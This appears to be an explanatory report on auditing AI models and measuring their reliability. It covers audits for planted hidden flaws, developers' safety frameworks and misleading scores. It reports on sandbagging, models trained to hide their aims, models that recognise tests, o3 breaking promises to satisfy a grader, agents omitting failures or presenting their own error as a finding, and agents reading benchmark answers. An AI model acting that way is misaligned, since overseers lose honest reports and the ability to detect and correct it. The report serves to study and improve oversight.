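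Training data can also reveal a flaw directly. Anthropic found that a tool for searching the data by meaning and tools for examining the model's internal activity were key to its agent finding the hidden aim. Permission to train the models helped the UK auditors because training on a single worked example of a test question was enough to restore the sandbagging models' full performance. But the same training sometimes improved models that weren't sandbagging, so it was better at removing sandbagging than at identifying which models had done it.

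### How the flaw was trained in

The method of planting a flaw can matter as much as the auditor's tools. Sheshadri and colleagues planted each behaviour in two ways, by training models on example conversations or on documents that describe the model behaving that way. They then trained the models not to confess, using a weaker and a stronger method. They report that before this step, models trained on documents confessed on about 51% of prompts and models trained on conversations on about 9%. The stronger method cut these figures to roughly 2% and 1%.

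Averaged across tools, agents found the flaw 51% of the time in models that had learned from documents and had weaker training against confessing. In models that had learned from conversations and had stronger training, they found it 22% of the time, and no tool beat ordinary chat by more than about two percentage points. At a 22% detection rate, a clean audit lowers the estimated chance of a flaw only from 10% to 8%. A developer that doesn't know which group its model most resembles can't know which detection rate to use.

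### Whether planted flaws resemble natural ones

Planted flaws may be unrealistically easy to find. Researchers usually plant them by briefly training a model on one subject, and Minder and colleagues found that this leaves traces of the subject even when the model is processing unrelated text. The broad kind of training that turns a raw model into a chatbot left few or no such traces. When they mixed an equal amount of unrelated text into the training data, their agents could no longer reliably identify the aim of the training. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* similarly found that the behavioural effects of training on one subject are concentrated in one direction of change in the weights.

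*The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026) tested this more directly. The researchers used seven training methods to give small models harmless habits, such as a preference for Italian food, and adjusted the training so that models with the same habit showed it about equally often. An AI tool that interprets internal activity identified the habit 41% of the time in these models, compared with 16% in models that had instead learned it from another model's answers. Models in which the researchers had blended the habit into ordinary training were also among the hardest to interpret. Mixing in unrelated data had no consistent effect, unlike in the work by Minder and colleagues.

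Other evidence suggests that planting a flaw can make it harder to find. The extra training can damage a model's general abilities, and *How to train your model organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) found that one common tool revealed less about damaged models. The paper also describes audits of 163 models with planted medical biases. The audits revealed more about bias based on a patient's race in models with better medical knowledge, but less about gender bias in models that were better at conversation. These correlations don't show that realism itself caused the differences.

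Models given a flaw to test auditors sometimes barely show it. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) found that only 7 of the 13 AuditBench models it checked clearly showed their planted behaviour. Missing a flaw that a model rarely displays is a smaller failure than the audit score implies. The check compared the models with Qwen3-14B, which is smaller than the model behind AuditBench's main results, so the finding may not apply to those results.

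The detection rate for natural flaws could therefore be higher or lower than the rate for planted ones. Szablewski and colleagues recommend testing each tool on models trained in many different ways. That would show whether a high score depends on one method of planting flaws, but it wouldn't show which method produces flaws most like natural ones.

#### Evidence from real models

Auditors have found flaws that nobody planted. Anthropic used its agents to help audit Claude Opus 4 before release, and one of them found a "spiritual bliss" state, in which the model drifts towards spiritual themes in long conversations. This shows that the tools can work on natural behaviour, but auditors can't calculate a detection rate from such successes because nobody knows how many other flaws the model had.

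Flaws found during later use can supply some of the missing cases. OpenAI's researchers already knew about calculator hacking in GPT-5.1 when they concluded that their automated search would have caught it. A stricter test would be to give the model to auditors who had never heard of the flaw.

A developer could also publish its audit findings before each release and compare them with what users and monitors discover in the following year. Each serious flaw they found that the audit had missed would lower the audit's measured detection rate. That rate would still be too high, because it would leave out flaws that nobody noticed.

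### What a track record would need

A useful track record would come from testing auditors on new flaws chosen by people outside the audit team. Sheshadri and colleagues refined their tools on 12 of the 56 AuditBench models, so their overall averages partly reflect performance on flaws used to refine the tools. The training data of new AI auditors may also include descriptions of AuditBench's 14 behaviours. Prasanna and colleagues avoided this by using an auditor whose training data predated AuditBench, but developers will want to use their newest models.

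The record would also need many more flaws. If auditors find every one, 11 flaws are enough to show a detection rate of at least 75% with 95% confidence, and 29 are enough for at least 90%. If the true rate is about 75%, measuring it to within 10 percentage points takes just over 70 flaws. These have to be different flaws, because running an agent 16 times on the same model mostly shows how consistent the agent is.

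Suppose auditors found 60 of 80 planted flaws and raised alarms on 4 of 80 sound models. If a model had a 10% chance of a flaw before the audit, a clean result would lower that chance to 2.8% and an alarm would raise it to about 63%. A developer could reasonably delay a release after such an alarm, but the delay would be hard to justify if auditors raised alarms on half of all sound models.

Reports should give the time auditors had alongside the detection rates. The UK auditors had 240 person-hours for five models, while Anthropic's researcher had two hours for five, after a program had done most of the work. A company that plans to finish an audit in an afternoon can learn little from a detection rate that takes 48 hours of expert time per model.

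The hardest requirement is to test auditors on models that can recognise an audit and behave well until it ends. Prasanna and colleagues note that no existing test model does this reliably, so current detection rates don't measure how well auditors catch models that do. Meanwhile, developers can make audits harder to recognise. Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* describes a "realism win rate", a measure of how easily audit conversations can be told apart from real use.

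## The criteria in developers' safety frameworks

An audit or red-team result affects a release only if someone has decided how to respond to it. Leading developers set out their rules in *safety frameworks*, published policies that state which risks call for which safeguards before a company trains or releases a model. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve developers with such a policy. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google follow similar steps. They test whether a model has reached a *capability threshold*, a level of ability that calls for stronger safeguards. If it has, the company adds safeguards, judges the remaining risk and decides whether to go ahead.

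| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version | 3.4 (July 2026) | 2 (April 2025) | 3.1 (April 2026) |
| What counts as sufficient | A "strong argument" that catastrophic harm will not become significantly more likely | Safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm | Remaining risk at "an acceptable level" |
| Who decides | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | Company leadership, advised by an internal safety group | "The appropriate governance function" |
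| Numerical limit on the chance of harm | None | None | None |

### From a measured ability to a release

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) describes the early steps most explicitly. Before a new model's first external release, Google tests it against *critical capability levels*, abilities that could contribute to severe harm without safeguards. For example, a model reaches the level for biological and similar weapons if it could help people with low or medium resources enough to increase expected harm on a severe scale. Models can improve between assessments, so Google also sets a lower *alert threshold* as a buffer. When a model reaches this threshold, staff assess how close it is to the critical level. They usually respond with safeguards, but they can also move the alert threshold if they judge the risk acceptable and the critical level still distant.

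A model that reaches a critical level needs a safety case before external release. For misuse, Google considers how well the safeguards work, how widely it will release the model, how often people have attempted such misuse, and what other companies' models already offer. If a similar model with few safeguards is publicly available, Google may judge that its own adds little risk. Koessler and colleagues warned about this kind of reasoning.

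In April 2026 Google added lower "tracked" levels to its safety framework for significant but less than severe harm. The one for misaligned behaviour applies when a model understands its situation and can get around basic oversight well enough that Google can't rule out a serious loss of human control. Google then assesses the risk periodically, including the risk from using the model inside the company.

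Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has four thresholds: help with known chemical and biological weapons, help with new ones, misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, and automated research. A model reaches the first if it can significantly help people with, say, an undergraduate science degree to make and use such a weapon. Anthropic's plan for models that reach this threshold includes filters on dangerous requests, access controls, red-teaming and protection against theft.

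Alongside this plan, Anthropic lists stricter recommendations for the whole industry, which it does not promise to follow alone. It argues that if one careful company paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. It promises to delay its most capable models only when it has a clear lead, or when every competitor with a comparable model has strong safeguards that Anthropic has not yet matched. It says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases.

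Anthropic publishes a *risk report* every three to six months, and a separate analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, decide whether the assessment is adequate. If they rely heavily on the argument that competitors' models are just as risky, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which appoints some of the board's members, must also approve the report.

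OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers biological and chemical weapons, hacking, and AI that improves itself. A model with "High" capability needs adequate safeguards before release, while one with "Critical" capability needs them even during development. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that, after a few days of tests and expert assessments, the company could not rule out critical hacking capability in Astra, a model it was still developing. OpenAI therefore applied the Critical level in August 2026 without waiting for proof that Astra had reached it. This led to more safeguards and scrutiny but not to a long halt, as OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra the following month.

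### Which numbers the frameworks contain

Anthropic's most precise numerical threshold is for automated research. A model crosses it if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times their cost, or if AI appears to have doubled the pace of AI progress. If a normal year multiplied the effective scale of AI training by 9, a year at double the pace would multiply it by 81, the same as two normal years.

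In July 2026 Anthropic clarified that progress has to actually speed up. If progress would have slowed to half its normal pace without AI tools, and the tools brought it back to normal, the model would not meet this part of the threshold, even though AI had doubled the pace. Anthropic argues that the trend might simply continue in that case, whereas the threshold is meant to catch a runaway acceleration. Google's equivalent has no figure and refers only to progress "substantially accelerating from historical rates". A 60% increase might therefore cross Google's threshold but not Anthropic's.

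None of these numbers limits the likelihood of harm. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of economic damage, but it doesn't say what chance of such harm is acceptable.

All three frameworks mostly exclude ordinary unreliability. According to The Decoder, OpenAI tracks only risks that are plausible, measurable, severe, new and irreversible. Anthropic reserves its policy for dangers such as threats to human existence, and Google deals with lesser risks under other policies. An agent that wiped a customer's database once in 10,000 sessions would wipe 1,000 databases over 10 million sessions without reaching any of the thresholds. A company deciding whether to give an agent access to its records therefore can't treat compliance with a safety framework as evidence that the agent will handle those records safely.

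The frameworks cover some failures that start small. Anthropic's threshold for misaligned AI includes inadvertent sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much more likely. A model that quietly corrupted its successor's safety tests could meet this threshold, even though nobody would be hurt at the time.

### How a safety case combines indicators

A safety case starts with a claim about harm and breaks it into smaller claims that evidence can support or refute. Suppose a developer claims that its model will cause less than one mass-casualty attack in 1,000 years. It estimates that 20 people a year will seriously try to misuse the model, that 10% of them will get past the safeguards, and that one in 1,000 of those will carry out an attack that would otherwise have failed:

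**20 × 10% × 1 in 1,000 = 0.002 attacks a year, or one in 500 years**

The claim fails, but it would hold if, for example, the developer halved the share of attackers who get past the safeguards. All the figures here are invented. In practice, the 10% would come from red-teaming, the one in 1,000 from trials of how much the model helps people, and the number of attackers, which is the hardest figure to obtain, from crime and intelligence data.

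As with layers of protection, the figures may not be independent, because people who are good at breaking safeguards may also be good at using dangerous information. If those who broke the safeguards were five times as likely to succeed as the average attacker, the model would cause an attack every 100 years. A good safety case has to include evidence about such links between its parts as well as evidence for each part.

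Anthropic's pilot report on sabotage by Claude Opus 4, published in 2025, made a case of this kind mostly in words. It argued that the model probably had no consistent dangerous goals, and that it could not reliably carry out complex sabotage without getting caught. Anthropic did not consider these two points sufficient alone, so it also examined the most likely routes to sabotage one by one. It concluded that the risk was very low but not negligible. METR reviewed the report and agreed with that overall conclusion.

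The argument that a model is safe because its abilities are limited gets weaker as models improve. Anthropic's current policy therefore allows a simple case based on limited ability at first, but calls for more evidence from monitoring, restrictions and tests of the model's behaviour as the risk becomes harder to rule out. The case for safety then depends more on audits, although their detection rates are still uncertain.

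#### What outside reviewers can check

Anthropic must commission an outside review of a risk report only if the report covers a model past the automated-research threshold and the public version omits too much for readers to judge its conclusions. Anthropic itself decides whether a model has passed the threshold. The Long-Term Benefit Trust can also request a review at other times.

The reviewing organisation must have no financial interest in Anthropic, and the Trust has to approve the choice. Reviewers see almost everything and can publish disagreements, including criticism of how Anthropic treated them, as long as they protect confidential information. But Anthropic asks for their comments within 30 days of receiving the report, so the comments can arrive after the chief executive has approved it. Anthropic says it will try to have reviews completed earlier.

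METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) shows how much confidentiality can limit what readers can check. It examined how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, which is the subject of the company's most precise threshold, though it was not a review of a risk report. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help competitors. Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgement of that evidence, much of which METR says had several plausible interpretations.

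Regular access would let outsiders follow changes over time instead of judging a single report. Anthropic says in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that it plans to embed evaluators from several organisations, with access comparable to that of its own risk assessors. The evaluators would verify safety practices, report incidents and track measures such as how well people oversee AI agents.

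### Pairing risk indicators with control indicators

To make such criteria more exact, the research group SaferAI recommends that a developer first state how much risk it will tolerate, then translate that tolerance into thresholds for two kinds of measurement (Campos, Papadatos, Roger et al., *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, 2025). *Key risk indicators*, such as a model's score on a test of biological knowledge, track sources of danger. *Key control indicators*, such as the share of attacks that safeguards stop, track how well the safeguards work. Once a risk indicator reaches its threshold, the matching control indicator must reach its own.

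To illustrate the method with the safety case above, suppose the developer tolerates one attack in 1,000 years and still expects 20 serious attackers a year.

| Chance that an attacker who gets through succeeds because of the model | Largest share of attackers who may get through |
|---|---|
| 1 in 20,000 | 100% (no safeguards needed) |
| 1 in 2,000 | 10% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 5% |
| 1 in 200 | 1% |

The first row gives the capability threshold, which the developer calculated from its tolerance instead of choosing directly. The other rows show what the safeguards must achieve as the model improves. If a model is in the third row and its safeguards let 10% of attackers through, the model fails. The developer then has to strengthen the safeguards, limit the model or openly change its tolerance.

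The result still depends on the estimate of 20 attackers. If there are 40, every permitted share in the table halves, and even a model in the first row needs safeguards that stop half of the attackers. The developer also has to show that a test score predicts success in a real attack. The method makes these guesses open to criticism, but they may still be wrong.

In *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), Stelling, Murray, Campos and colleagues scored twelve companies' frameworks on 65 criteria from established risk management, with results from 8% to 35%. A company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 52%, so companies could improve considerably by copying each other. Hardly any framework included a numerical risk tolerance or specified which capabilities would make the company pause development.

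The study shares several authors with the SaferAI proposal, so companies naturally score higher for following the approach those authors favour. The study also predates the 2026 versions of Anthropic's and Google's frameworks. It graded documents rather than safety, so a company with excellent safeguards could score low by describing them poorly. The low scores are better evidence that outsiders can't verify from the frameworks whether safeguards are adequate than that the companies' models are dangerous.

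### What the law requires

Laws now build on these policies, as GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* notes. California's SB 53 requires the largest developers to publish and follow a framework that describes their thresholds for catastrophic risk, their safeguards and their use of outside assessors. They must review the framework every year and explain any material change within 30 days. The state can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

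SB 53 lets developers choose their own thresholds. A company that promised to stop 99% of attacks could break the law by stopping 98%, but it could comply with a promise to "consider" outside advice just by considering it. The law therefore makes developers' promises more credible but also gives them a reason to promise less.

Developers who sign the EU's code of practice agree to define measurable tiers of risk, mainly in terms of capabilities, including at least one tier that their model has not yet reached. They must justify why the risk at a given tier is acceptable, leave a margin for error, and not proceed with a model if its risk is unacceptable. But the code sets no common limit on the probability of a catastrophe, so two signatories can accept different amounts of risk.

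METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) shows what a framework based mainly on the code could look like. OpenAI (2026) published a separate governance framework to explain how its practices meet the European and Californian requirements, while keeping its Preparedness Framework as the foundation.

### Limits based on perplexity

In November 2026, OpenAI proposed criteria that several companies could share. Two of its leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, argue in *People must remain in control of the future* for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, the limits could loosen as safety methods and human abilities improve, and a developer would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each one. The first limit would depend on whether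 people can still monitor what models do. OpenAI has not said where that limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke it.

OpenAI suggests measuring progress by *perplexity*, which reflects how well a model predicts text:

**perplexity = e^(average loss)**

The *loss* is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct next token, so better predictions mean a lower loss. A model that always gave the correct token a one-in-four chance would have a perplexity of 4. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, argues that most of the intelligence in modern AI comes from this kind of prediction, and that other techniques mainly put that intelligence to use. Pachocki also published OpenAI's own figures, although they give competitors a clearer picture of the company's position.

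Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Kaplan published Anthropic's loss curve and welcomed shared measures, but saw three drawbacks in basing a limit on loss. Loss does not capture what models learn from reinforcement learning, the later stage of training that teaches them to write code and solve problems by trial and error. Developers can also change a model's loss by changing how they train or test it. And a limit on loss would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which could be more dangerous.

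Figures from Kaplan's reply, as summarised in oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), support the first objection.

| Model | Loss | Score on an index of capabilities |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A rule against models with a loss below 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which scored 12 points higher. Each company also measures loss on its own code. Outsiders can therefore compare the slopes of the two companies' curves but not their levels, and a limit that applied to both companies would require a shared test.

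A limit on perplexity could still slow progress. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov estimated how quickly open-weight models became more capable when their perplexity stayed the same. Their scores rose about half as fast as those of the best open-weight models, with a 95% confidence interval of 35% to 75%. If this also held for leading closed models, a limit would at most roughly halve the pace of progress, and it might slow it less because companies would put more effort into methods the limit didn't restrict.

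Perplexity could at best serve as a risk indicator. It measures ability, so a developer would also need a control indicator, such as the share of harmful actions its monitors catch, for the other half of OpenAI's proposal. In reply, Kaplan favours tracking several measures together, including models' ability to evade monitoring and how much AI speeds up AI research.

### Whether self-set criteria can show adequacy

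Developers have a reasonable case for keeping their criteria flexible. Anthropic originally reassessed its models every three months of further training, but found that this made its teams run frequent tests instead of better ones. It also dropped a sixfold safety buffer before a capability threshold because it thought the science was too immature to justify an exact figure. Predefined tests can miss new dangers or trigger on harmless abilities. Google accepts that its assessments will often be partly subjective, and wants safeguards proportionate to the risk so that they don't needlessly hold back innovation.

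The same freedom lets a company change a standard just when it has to meet it. On 14 May 2025, Anthropic narrowed its security standard for models that might help with biological weapons, so that it no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders. Eight days later it released Claude Opus 4 under that standard. Anthropic argued that such models were more likely to cause harm through a universal jailbreak than through theft, and that few employees could steal one. That may well be right, but outsiders can't tell from such a late change whether the company was fixing a flaw in the standard or avoiding a failure to meet it.

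Larger commitments have changed too. According to GovAI, Anthropic promised in its first policy to pause development if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. In the 2026 version, it replaced that promise with the narrower ones described above. Anthropic was open about the change and its reasons, but anyone who had relied on the original promise as evidence of future safety would have been wrong.

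Critics also object that some criteria are too vague for a developer to fail. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* argues that OpenAI's sections on safeguards mostly don't state how much assurance is required, so they commit the company to little. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) had presented stronger requirements for minimising risk as a main improvement. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* welcomes Google's new capability levels and stronger security, but finds the governance section thin and outside accountability limited.

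The critics are right that a phrase such as "acceptable level" can't show adequacy by itself, because the company that wants to release the model also decides what is acceptable. But a criterion doesn't have to state a probability of catastrophe for a company to fail it. For example, Anthropic's plan for models past its automated-research threshold includes making its internal red team better at finding jailbreaks than all the participants in its bug bounties combined. If outsiders keep finding serious jailbreaks that the team missed, the company will not have met that goal, however often it changes the team's methods.

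## How good scores can mislead

A company can meet its own criterion without making its model more reliable, because results can also improve for other reasons. Incident counts fall when people report less, self-driving cars go more miles between disengagements when test drivers are slow to take over, and red teams find fewer faults when they work fewer hours. Test scores and human review can mislead in similar ways.

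### When a score becomes a target

*Goodhart's law*, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. Suppose a company judges its customer-service agent by the share of requests it closes. At first, the agent has solved most of the requests it closes. If the company then trains the agent to close more requests, the agent may learn to close ones it hasn't solved, so the score rises while the service gets worse.

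A score can also rise because a developer picks the version with the best result. Suppose 20 versions of an agent all succeed on 90% of tasks, and the developer tests each on 400 tasks. The best version will score about 92.8% by chance alone, so its failure rate will look like 7.2% instead of 10%. The developer can correct this by retesting that version on *held-out tasks*, which were not used for training or selection. But the tasks are no longer held out if the developer keeps using their results to choose versions.

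Held-out tasks are less useful if the model itself has learned to aim for the score. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) studied this in OpenAI's o3. It defines a model as *reward-seeking* to the extent that its behaviour depends on what it has learned about its *grader*, the automated process that scores its answers. As long as the grader rewards what the developer wants, a reward-seeking model and a well-intentioned one behave the same way.

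To tell them apart, the researchers trained two copies of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. In one copy's documents, OpenAI's grader rewarded completing the task at all costs, while the company's leadership demanded honesty. The other copy's documents reversed these preferences. Each copy then had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool, even though it needed the tool to finish a coding task.

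| Version of o3 | Broke its promise when the grader wanted the task completed | Broke its promise when the grader wanted honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version had broken its promise about as often before it saw any of the documents, so the documents did not create the behaviour. Only the documents in which the grader rewarded honesty changed the behaviour much. The pattern was similar in a second test, in which the model had to falsify a report to succeed.

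Højmark and colleagues also tested harmless choices of coding style, such as single or double quotation marks, at four stages of training. Averaged over 14 coding tests, the models followed the grader over users, OpenAI's leadership and an invented EU law more often as training progressed. Their choices between any two of the other three changed much less. The trend was clear on two of the four main tests and smaller or uncertain on the other two. The models all came from a training run without safety training, so the percentages don't describe the o3 that OpenAI released.

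A reward-seeking model may score high on an honesty test only because it expected the grader to reward honesty, and it could score just as high on a fresh set of honesty tests. The two-copy method can show whether this is the reason, but it requires permission to train the model, and Højmark and colleagues limit their conclusions to the kinds of task they tested.

### When models recognise a test

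*Evaluation awareness*, a model's recognition that someone is testing it, can make the model behave better in tests than in real use. To measure this in GPT-5.2, Williams and colleagues asked the model to label complete records of its work as tests or real use, searched its reasoning for signs that it had noticed an alignment test, and searched for any reasoning about how its work would be overseen or graded.

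| Source of the records | Labelled as a test when asked | Reasoning mentioned an alignment test | Reasoning about oversight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real conversations | 5.38% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Simulated deployment | 5.12% | 0.007% | 0.076% |
| Tests for scheming | 99.99% | 26.8% | 61.9% |
| Tests for reward hacking | 100% | 1.2% | 76.0% |
| SWE-Bench, a coding test | 100% | 0% | 29.1% |

The first column shows that the model can recognise nearly every test when asked, often from obvious cues such as exam-style questions. The other two columns are better evidence of what it considers unprompted, but they may be too low because a model can recognise a test without writing that it has. Højmark and colleagues cite an Anthropic finding that a tool reading Claude Opus 4.8's internal activity detected awareness of a grader in about 5% of training episodes, even where the model never mentioned one.

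A model can score better on safety tests by recognising more of them, without behaving any better in real use. Suppose a model misbehaves in 1% of real cases and 1% of the tests it doesn't recognise, but in only 0.1% of the tests it does. If it recognises 90% of tests, its measured rate is 0.19%. If its successor recognises 99%, the measured rate falls to about 0.11%, although the rate in real use is still 1%.

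OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November 2026, reports that the model showed more signs of knowing it was under evaluation. The UK AI Security Institute warned in December that leading models are becoming harder to oversee.

The main countermeasure is to build tests from real use. As the table shows, this worked well for chat but less well for GPT-6 Astra's simulated coding tasks. Developers can also compare test results with behaviour after release, but this comes too late to prevent the first failures and could miss misbehaviour if the model acts differently when it expects monitoring.

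### Failures that agents don't report

Users often learn of an agent's failure from its summary of its work. OpenAI found that GPT-6.2 Astra and its sister model Sol did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, but in two tests they more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file.

An agent can look more reliable simply by reporting fewer of its failures. If an agent fails on 100 of 10,000 tasks and reports 80 of the failures, a company that relies on those reports will record a failure rate of 0.8%. If the next version also fails on 100 of 10,000 tasks but reports only 50, the recorded rate falls to 0.5%, while unreported failures rise from 20 to 50.

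An agent can also report the effects of its own mistake as a finding. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes a pilot experiment that GPT-6 Astra ran on other AI models. Astra set their output limit too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. Someone who read only the conclusion would have had no reason to suspect a mistake.

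The best protection is to check the outcome independently of the agent's account. For a refund or a booking, a program can compare the company's records before and after the agent acts. Research and analysis usually have no such record, so an expert has to inspect the method as well as the answer, which can take much of the time the agent saved. OpenAI substantially reduced the omissions by adding instructions to its coding agent, Codex, but a company would still need independent checks to know how many remain.

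### Errors in the test itself

A team at Princeton University audited the software that ran its agents on the GAIA benchmark and found three ways the agents could reach the answers. The software gave the agent only the task, but the answer was in the same file, which the agent could open and read. Other file paths contained GAIA's name, which showed the agent which benchmark it was taking. Copies of the answers were also online, and in many cases the agent went straight to one.

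The team removed the answers and the name from the files, and blocked common sites that host GAIA. An agent with web access might still find a less common copy. The audit also found faults that lowered scores, including a missing software component that made the agent fail every task with an Excel file. Repairing a test can therefore raise or lower scores even when the agent stays the same.

The Princeton team's first formula for outcome consistency had a different problem. For each task, it divided the variance of the results by the largest variance possible at that success rate, then subtracted the answer from 1. But it used a version of variance meant for estimating a wider population from a sample, which is larger by a factor of K ÷ (K − 1) for K runs. With five runs, every task with mixed results therefore scored:

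**1 − 5 ÷ 4 = −0.25**

The software turned negative scores into zero, so a task with four successes in five got the same score as one with three in five. If an agent had improved from three successes to four on every task, its consistency score would have stayed at 0, whereas the corrected formula would raise it from 0.04 to 0.36. Four people outside the team independently noticed the mistake in the preprint.

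#### Wrong answer keys

Of the 50 airline tasks in τ-bench, 24 were faulty, with problems such as wrong answers in the key and ambiguous instructions. If correct work were marked wrong on all 24, a perfect agent would score 52%. When Rabanser and colleagues excluded the faulty tasks, accuracy rose significantly, and safety and predictability improved for almost every agent.

Predictability improved most because an agent that is confident and right looks overconfident when the answer key is wrong. Consistency did not reliably improve, which makes sense because an agent that gives the same correct answer five times still counts as perfectly consistent if a wrong key fails it every time.

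Such faults may be common. Epoch AI reviewed eight benchmarks in October 2026. Mantell and Stewart report in *The Epoch Brief* that it verified one, judged three flawed, and could not judge the other four because they had not provided enough information.

#### Mistakes by AI judges

An AI judge's mistakes matter more as failures become rarer. Suppose a judge misses 20% of rule violations and wrongly flags 2% of runs without one. If the agent breaks a rule in 10% of runs, the judge flags 9.8% of runs, which is close to the true rate. If the true rate falls to 1%, the judge flags 2.8%, and most of those are false alarms. Replacing it with a judge that wrongly flags only 1% of clean runs would then cut the measured rate by about a third, with no change in the agent.

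Developers can have people regrade a random sample of runs, including some that the judge passed, or they can avoid using AI judges. The Remote Labor Index tests AI on real freelance projects, and according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, people judge every piece of work by comparing it with a paid professional's version. But human grading takes more time, and graders can disagree, as the MIT tracker's experts did about severity.

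Publishing a test lets outsiders find its errors, as happened with the Princeton formula, but it also exposes the answers to models. One solution is to publish the method and some sample tasks, and have an independent organisation keep the remaining tasks secret. Users then have to trust that organisation to find the errors in those tasks.

### Tests that don't resemble the work

Two models with nearly the same benchmark scores can differ widely on real work. In November 2026, Hong tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tie on Epoch's index of many benchmarks, but Fable scored 17 points higher on the real tasks.

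Hong and colleagues report that GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 both averaged 65% in the previous round. They explain that the score is the share of checklist items that the work satisfied, using the same standards as for human staff. A model can reach 65% by meeting the easier requirements and missing the ones that make the work usable. Epoch would have rejected or sent back every piece of this work if an employee had submitted it.

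The models did better on clearly defined work such as coding and data analysis than on work that called for judgement. For example, Fable 5.1 saw many examples of Epoch's graphic style and still produced a cluttered chart. Benchmarks tend to favour clearly defined work because it is easier to grade.

Test designers can also make tasks unrepresentative on purpose. Epoch AI's *What do economic value benchmarks tell us* describes APEX-Agents, a benchmark of tasks written by bankers, consultants and lawyers. Its designers used language models to make some tasks harder, and it is unclear how much less like ordinary work those tasks became. Harder tasks make it easier to distinguish between strong models, but they are a poor basis for estimating how often a model will fail in ordinary use.

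Even a representative index may include skills that a particular company doesn't need. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that Astra scored 166 to Fable 5.1's 164 on Epoch's overall index, but 164 to Fable's 167 on software engineering. A company choosing a coding agent by the overall index would have picked the model with the lower software engineering score.

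Companies can address this by testing models on their own work, but this is expensive, so the samples are usually small. Epoch's October round had 11 tasks. By the calculation behind the rule of three, a model that completed all 11 could still have a failure rate of 24%. Tests this small can't show that a model's failures are rare, though they can reveal that it isn't ready.

Changing a test's tasks also makes progress harder to follow. Epoch dropped a simple chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually do it acceptably in one try. If tasks are removed whenever models master them, the average score can stay flat while the models improve.

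### Averages that hide severe failures

A falling failure rate can hide an increase in harm if minor errors become rarer and severe ones more common. The following invented example compares two versions of an agent over 100,000 tasks each.

| | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Minor errors, $10 each | 1,000 | 500 |
| Severe errors, $50,000 each | 2 | 4 |
| All errors | 1,002 | 504 |
| Total damage | $110,000 | $205,000 |

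The new version makes half as many errors but does nearly twice as much damage. A severity score may not show this either. On the Princeton scale, which counts a minor violation as 0.25 and a severe one as 1, the total falls from 252 to 129. The scale treats a severe error as four times as bad as a minor one, but here it does 5,000 times as much damage.

In a milder case from Princeton's published results, two agents had the same overall reliability score (0.84) and safety score (0.98). Both broke a rule in about 4% of tasks, but the average severity of their violations was 0.29 for one and 0.55 for the other. Some of that difference may be chance, because each agent committed few violations.

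Companies can avoid the problem by reporting a separate failure rate for each band of severity, with limits set in advance. But the severe band contains very few cases. If the two versions in the example were equally likely to make a severe error, the new one would still make at least four of the six about a third of the time. A company shouldn't wait for statistical proof. It can investigate each severe failure to find out whether the new version introduced the cause.

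### When people check less

Rabanser and colleagues treat the person who reviews an assistant's work as a safeguard, but that person may become less careful as the assistant improves and its errors become rarer. Laboratory experiments on visual search, such as looking for weapons in X-rayed bags, found that people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. Reviewing an agent's code or refunds is a different task, so the effect there could be larger or smaller.

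Suppose an agent makes 100 errors in 10,000 tasks and its reviewer catches 90 of them, so 10 get through. A new version makes 20 errors, but the reviewer now expects the work to be right and catches only 8. Twelve errors get through, so customers are slightly worse off even though the agent makes 80% fewer errors. The reviewer would need to catch at least half of the new version's errors to let no more than 10 through.

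The company's own records would make the new version look even better than it is. If the company counts only the errors that reviewers catch, the total falls from 90 to 8, or by 91%. An inattentive reviewer lets more errors through, and those errors are missing from the count.

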